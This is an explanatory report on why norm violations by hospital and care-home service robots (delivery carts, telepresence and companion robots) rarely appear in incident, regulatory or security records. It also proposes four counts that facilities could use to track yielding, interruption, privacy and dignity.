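A benchmark such as NormAct can count norm violations because its designers wrote a check for each one. In a working hospital, a violation is recorded only if someone notices it, thinks it worth reporting and knows where to report it. The public knows about the patient who ended up in the basement at St. Olavs because researchers interviewed a nurse, and about the nurse wedged into the corner of a lift in Tacoma because a journalist talked to her colleague. Neither account mentions an injury or an official report.

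### Where a complaint without an injury could go

Many hospitals ask staff to report near misses as well as injuries, so their incident systems are the obvious place to look for problems with robots, but the relevant reports are hard to find. The Common Formats, a set of reporting forms that a US government agency publishes for hospitals, sort events into types such as falls, medication errors and device problems, and have no separate type for robots. A nurse could file an incident with a robot in a lift as a device problem or under "other". A manager who wanted to know how often the robots caused trouble would then have to read the descriptions one by one. Some hospitals may have added their own category for robots, but outsiders can't easily check because hospitals usually keep these reports confidential.

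Regulators' records cover only some robots. In both the United States and the European Union, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A cart that carries linen generally has no such purpose, even if it often encounters patients. Companion robots may or may not be medical devices. AccessGUDID's *PARO Robot* (2020), an entry in the US database of medical devices, lists the robot seal as a biofeedback device for problems that include anxiety, agitation and wandering. Leobotics' sales page, *Personal assistance robot Paro Inno'Med*, calls it a Class 1 medical device, presumably under European rules. A robot cat sold only for company would probably not be a medical device, even if residents used it in the same way.

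Even when a robot is a medical device, breaches of social norms may go unreported because the reporting rules are about harm. American hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. A home whose resident refuses to go to bed without PARO would normally have nothing to report. MedSun, a network through which the FDA collects reports from more than 300 clinical facilities, covers only medical devices, which excludes robotic linen carts.

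PSNet's *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2017) summarises a study of the FDA's adverse-event reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. Device malfunctions contributed to many of the incidents. Nobody seems to have published a similar analysis for delivery or companion robots, so it is unclear how many reports about them the FDA's database holds, if any.

No well-documented collision between a service robot and a person in a hospital or care home seems to have been published, including in public databases of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies Delivery Robot Reportedly Injures Arizona State University Employee* describes a robot that reportedly reversed into a woman in September 2023, but on a university campus. Another entry does involve hospitals, but it is a collection of malfunctions in robotic surgery. As with ultraviolet exposures, the lack of published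 cases doesn't prove that there have been none, since a minor injury such as a bruised shin would be unlikely to reach these databases.

### The video doctor in Fremont

One widely known incident involved no malfunction or physical injury. In March 2019, an ambulance took Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease, to the Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California, where he died two days later. One evening during his stay, a nurse looked in to say that a doctor would be making his rounds, according to CBS News' *Fremont Kaiser Patient Told He's Dying Via Tele-Robot Doctor Visit* (2019). A robot then rolled into the intensive care room with a doctor on its screen. The doctor said that there was "no lung left" and that he didn't know whether Quintana would get home.

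Quintana's granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, was with him and had expected a routine visit. He was hard of hearing in his right ear, and the robot could not reach the other side of the bed, so she had to repeat the doctor's words to him. His daughter Catherine, who had just left, said such news should come from a human being. In CBS News' *Bereaved Family Upset Kaiser Used Robot To Tell Father He Would Die*, she said the technology suited "more casual medical information" and that the family had received no notice of its use.

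Kaiser regretted falling short of the family's expectations but defended the visit. It called the word "robot" inaccurate for a live conversation with a doctor. It said the visit followed earlier ones in person and did not deliver the initial diagnosis. Kaiser added that video allows a small hospital to have a critical care specialist available at any hour, and that a nurse or doctor is always in the room to explain the technology.

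These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The family already knew that Quintana was dying, but they may not have known that he had only days left and might not go home. It is less clear whether a nurse was present, because CBS News reports that Wilharm was alone with her grandfather when the nurse looked in but doesn't say whether the nurse stayed.

Kaiser is right that a person chose the words, and a tactless doctor can do as badly at the bedside. Steve Pantilat, a palliative care specialist who did not know the details of the case, told CBS News that not all in-person conversations are compassionate and that video visits had done wonders for patients and families. But a doctor in the room could probably have walked round the bed to Quintana's better ear. The robot couldn't, so his granddaughter had to tell him that he was dying, which was a failure of dignity whatever the machine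 is called.

Device reporting would not have captured any of this, because the equipment apparently worked as designed. Innolitics' copy of a 2012 FDA clearance, *REMOTE PRESENCE SYSTEM, MODEL RP-VITA (K123229)*, gives an idea of what the regulator examines in a robot of this kind, though nothing identifies it as the Fremont model. The manufacturer tested that the robot stopped if a critical part of its obstacle detection failed, and that it slowed down in doorways less than three feet wide. Its approved uses include critical care assessments. The tests did not cover whether a doctor should use it to tell someone that he is dying. The public knows about Quintana because his granddaughter filmed the visit and his family spoke to reporters.

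### Security flaws in TUG

Security flaws are documented much more thoroughly, even when nobody has used them to do harm. In December 2021, the security company Cynerio found several in TUG, the delivery robot that had annoyed the oncology nurses. From January 2022, Cynerio worked with the manufacturer, Aethon, through the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, according to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*. CISA's advisory, *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, lists five flaws in the system that hospitals use to control and communicate with the robots.

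The most serious flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and could have let an intruder take control of the robots without logging in. The others put user accounts and the robots' management pages at risk. Together, the flaws could have interrupted the service, given an attacker full control of the robots or exposed sensitive information. An intruder could presumably have deliberately parked a cart across a corridor, breaking the norm of yielding.

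Aethon released version 24 of the software to fix the flaws. It also checked every site to make sure that firewalls were active and to install the update. CISA advised hospitals to keep such systems off the internet and separate from their business networks, and reported no known public exploits aimed at these flaws. The US health department (HHS) passed on the warning in its *ICS Advisory* (2022). OECD's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Hospital Robots Expose Patient Safety and Privacy Risks* (2022), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, classes the flaws as a hazard rather than an incident because there were no reports of harm.

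These security flaws have reference numbers, severity scores and a documented repair, although nobody is known to have exploited them. The incident with the nurse in the corner of the lift has none of these. Security researchers have an agreed way to report a problem before it hurts anyone, and manufacturers expect their reports. A hospital could cheaply set up something similar with its robot supplier, such as a form for staff and a promise that an engineer will answer within a week.

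### Deliveries, kilometres and hours saved

Hospitals and manufacturers mostly publish figures on how much work their robots do. In Moscow, six delivery robots have worked in two city hospitals since March 2026. Moskva News Agency's *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026) gives the deputy mayor's figures for the first three months. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

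| | Pirogov hospital (No. 1) | Filatov hospital (No. 15) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 2,685 | 1,905 | 4,590 |
| Distance | 1,682 km | 360 km | 2,042 km |
| Load | About 1.5 tonnes | About 0.7 tonnes | About 2.2 tonnes |
| Distance per delivery | 0.63 km | 0.19 km | 0.44 km |

The deputy mayor said that the robots had saved staff nearly 3,000 hours and that a survey had found staff satisfied. In Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В стационарах используют роботов на всех этапах оказания медпомощи* (2026), a senior intensive care nurse praises how easily the robots drive round obstacles. Neither article gives a number for blocked corridors, interruptions, calls for help or failed deliveries.

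The hours saved are hard to reconcile with the distances. Three thousand hours is about 39 minutes per delivery, but the average delivery covered less than half a kilometre. Walking all 2,042 kilometres at four kilometres an hour would take about 510 hours. Doubling that to allow for walking back accounts for only about a third of the saving. Waiting for lifts and handing over samples would account for some of the rest, but the city didn't explain in its announcement how it arrived at the figure.

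Diligent Robotics (2025) announced that Moxi had completed 1.1 million deliveries and 125,000 lift rides without help. Readers could calculate how often the robot crowds or delays people in lifts if the company also published the number of such incidents. The company also said Moxi was in over 30 health systems, whereas Serve reported just over 25 hospital facilities six months later. The earlier total may have included former customers.

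Aethon gives an award for the most miles traveled by a single robot. Parkview Health's *Newest fleet of robots continue supporting safety and efficiency at PRMC* (2024) reports that one of the hospital group's TUGs won it with 1,194 miles in a year. Publishing such numbers is reasonable, since hospitals buy carts to move things, but a cart that made everyone else move out of its way would probably do better on all of them.

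### Forty studies of hospital robots

Researchers could count what operators leave out, but they more often ask for opinions. Rasmussen and colleagues screened 501 articles and reviewed 40 on hospital employees' experience of robots, including surgical ones. Based on the study designs they list, 20 used only interviews, questionnaires or surveys, eight included observation, 11 were reviews or position papers, and one was a pilot.

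These labels are rough. The list describes the Vienna care hospital study as interviews and a questionnaire, although its researchers also watched the lobby for 12 hours. One of the eight studies labelled observational is about nurses' time pressure and intention to leave their jobs, which sounds more like a survey. Even allowing for these errors, only about a fifth of the studies involved watching what people and robots did.

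Rasmussen and colleagues sorted the findings into seven barriers and seven things that help. Nineteen studies mentioned usefulness as a reason to accept a robot, and in four studies, staff would tolerate inconvenience if the robot helped enough. Eleven studies reported resentment or scepticism, and five linked robots to extra work and more errors. Most of the barriers had organisational causes, which fits the experience at MultiCare and in the Danish hospitals.

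None of the review's 14 themes is about yielding or dignity. Four studies reported that robots disrupted work while staff were adapting to them, which is similar to interruption. Three studies raised privacy concerns about robots that talk, which the review lists under design limitations. The review covers employees, not patients, so it was unlikely to find much about dignity.

Nine studies found that early scepticism faded as staff got to know the robot. The robot may have worked better than they had expected, or they may have got used to stepping aside for it, and a survey of opinions can't easily distinguish the two. Most of the navigation papers reviewed by Chhetri and colleagues measured how the robot moved, and few asked the people who had met it. Both kinds of evidence are necessary, because counting how often a robot enters a room doesn't show whether the patient felt humiliated.

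### Relatives who visit by robot

For *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, Ren, Wong and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 staff, individually or in groups, at a hospital and four care homes in British Columbia, Canada. Residents' relatives were using Double, a screen on wheels that they could drive from a phone or computer. In the care homes, the robot stood in a resident's room for two to 12 months, and relatives could call in at any hour without the resident having to press anything.

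Staff liked not having to set up every call. A social worker recalled how delighted a daughter in Europe was to find that she could steer the robot down the hallway. At one care home, relatives used the robot to translate between Cantonese-speaking residents and the English-speaking therapists who gave them acupuncture. The main complaints were that the robot was too quiet for some residents and, at 7.3 kilograms, too heavy for some staff to carry.

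One supervisor said staff had also been afraid that relatives would watch them through the robot and complain, but she thought training had dealt with this. Training can explain when the camera is on, but it can't stop a relative from calling at three in the morning. Some rooms had two beds, so a relative could also call while a carer was washing the other resident. The hospital's arrangement was better. Staff kept the robot at the nursing station and brought it to the patient ten minutes before a scheduled call, which gave them time to draw a curtain.

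Double's screen has a button that lets a resident end a call, but in this study relatives ended every call. Residents may have been enjoying the calls, but some had dementia and may not have known what the button was for. This finding, one of the few in the study about what people did rather than what they thought, raises doubts about whether residents could refuse a visit.

Ren and colleagues chose staff who were active in introducing the robot. Their team had also run the training, with bubble tea and prizes, so the interviews probably make the robot look more popular than it was. *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness* (Austbø, Testad and Gjestsen, 2025) reports a trial of a similar video robot with five residents of a Norwegian care home, and interviews with eight relatives and staff. Most of the comments were positive, but one resident became agitated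 after a call and needed attention from staff. This comes from a remark in a staff interview, and a questionnaire about ease of use would not have recorded it.

### What standards and law require

ISO 13482, a 2014 international standard, sets safety requirements for personal care robots other than medical devices. Manufacturers who follow it must assess and reduce hazards such as collisions, navigation errors, mental stress and people's failure to notice the robot. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A revision of the standard widens its scope from personal care robots to service robots, a term that better describes robotic hospital carts, but it is still a safety standard.

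The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers slightly more than collisions, because designers must also consider the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. Where relevant, machines with self-evolving behaviour must respond appropriately to people and tell their operators clearly what they are about to do. This comes close to requiring polite behaviour by law, and it might have helped the Vienna staff who couldn't predict their robot. But the requirement for self-evolving machines doesn't cover a cart that follows fixed rules. It also defines "operators" as people who run or maintain the machine, so it doesn't require the machine to tell patients what it is about to do.

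The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection. It requires hospitals to have a legal basis for using personal data, to collect no more than they need and to tell people what they collect. Hospitals must also report most data breaches to the authorities within 72 hours, so a violation can produce an official record even when it causes no physical injury. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA protects patient information held by healthcare providers. It permits incidental disclosures, such as an overheard remark, if the provider took reasonable precautions.

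| Norm | Safety standard and machinery law | Data-protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding | Covers avoiding collisions, but not whose errand goes first | Not covered |
| Interruption | Covered only if it causes stress serious enough to count as a hazard | Not covered |
| Privacy | Hardly covered | Covers personal information, but not access to a room as such |
| Dignity | Covered only through stress | Covered only through control over personal information |

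A laser-guided cart could comply with all of these rules and still enter a room while a patient is using a commode. Law on care homes comes closer to forbidding this. US federal regulations require nursing homes that receive public money to treat residents with respect and dignity and to protect their privacy during personal care. The regulations can apply to robots without mentioning them, because the home is responsible for whatever it lets into the room. Inspectors can record a violation even if nobody was hurt, and their reports are public. A resident's family could already complain about a robot, though no published inspection seems to have dealt with one.

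### Four things a facility could count

A hospital or care home could start without waiting for a regulator, using one count for yielding, one for interruption and two for privacy and dignity.

| Measure | What to count | How the number could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Yields per encounter | How often the robot moves aside or waits, divided by how often it meets someone in a corridor, doorway or lift | A robot with an emergency drug shouldn't always yield |
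| Interruptions per shift | Calls for help, announcements and alarms that take someone from a task | Some interruptions are necessary |
| Entries without consent | Visits to rooms whose occupants have not agreed to them | A patient may agree at noon and object at midnight |
| Refusals honoured | How often the robot or its handler stops or leaves when someone objects, divided by the number of objections | People who cannot speak or push the robot away may not be counted |

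Some of these counts would take very little work. The El Carme researchers already logged 225 calls for help in seven weeks, or about one and a half per eight-hour shift, and 7,656 room inspections. If patients had to agree beforehand, all of those inspections would have counted as entries without consent. Their paper also reported the falls that the robot missed.

Yielding is harder to count automatically. Suppose a cart meets 200 people in a day and gives way to 150 of them. That 75 per cent rate is acceptable if the cart was carrying urgent blood when the other 50 stepped aside, but poor if those people were pushing beds. The robot's log can show who stopped but may not show why, so someone would have to watch for an hour or two a week and compare their notes with the log. Refusals need an observer even more, since a resident with dementia may refuse by turning her head.

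The facility should publish these figures beside the number of deliveries, because an idle robot interrupts no one. Where it can, it should log times and places rather than pictures, which could themselves violate privacy. Managers would also have to avoid tracking individual nurses. If they used the interruption log to find out who had been slow to help the robot, nurses would soon stop reporting interruptions.
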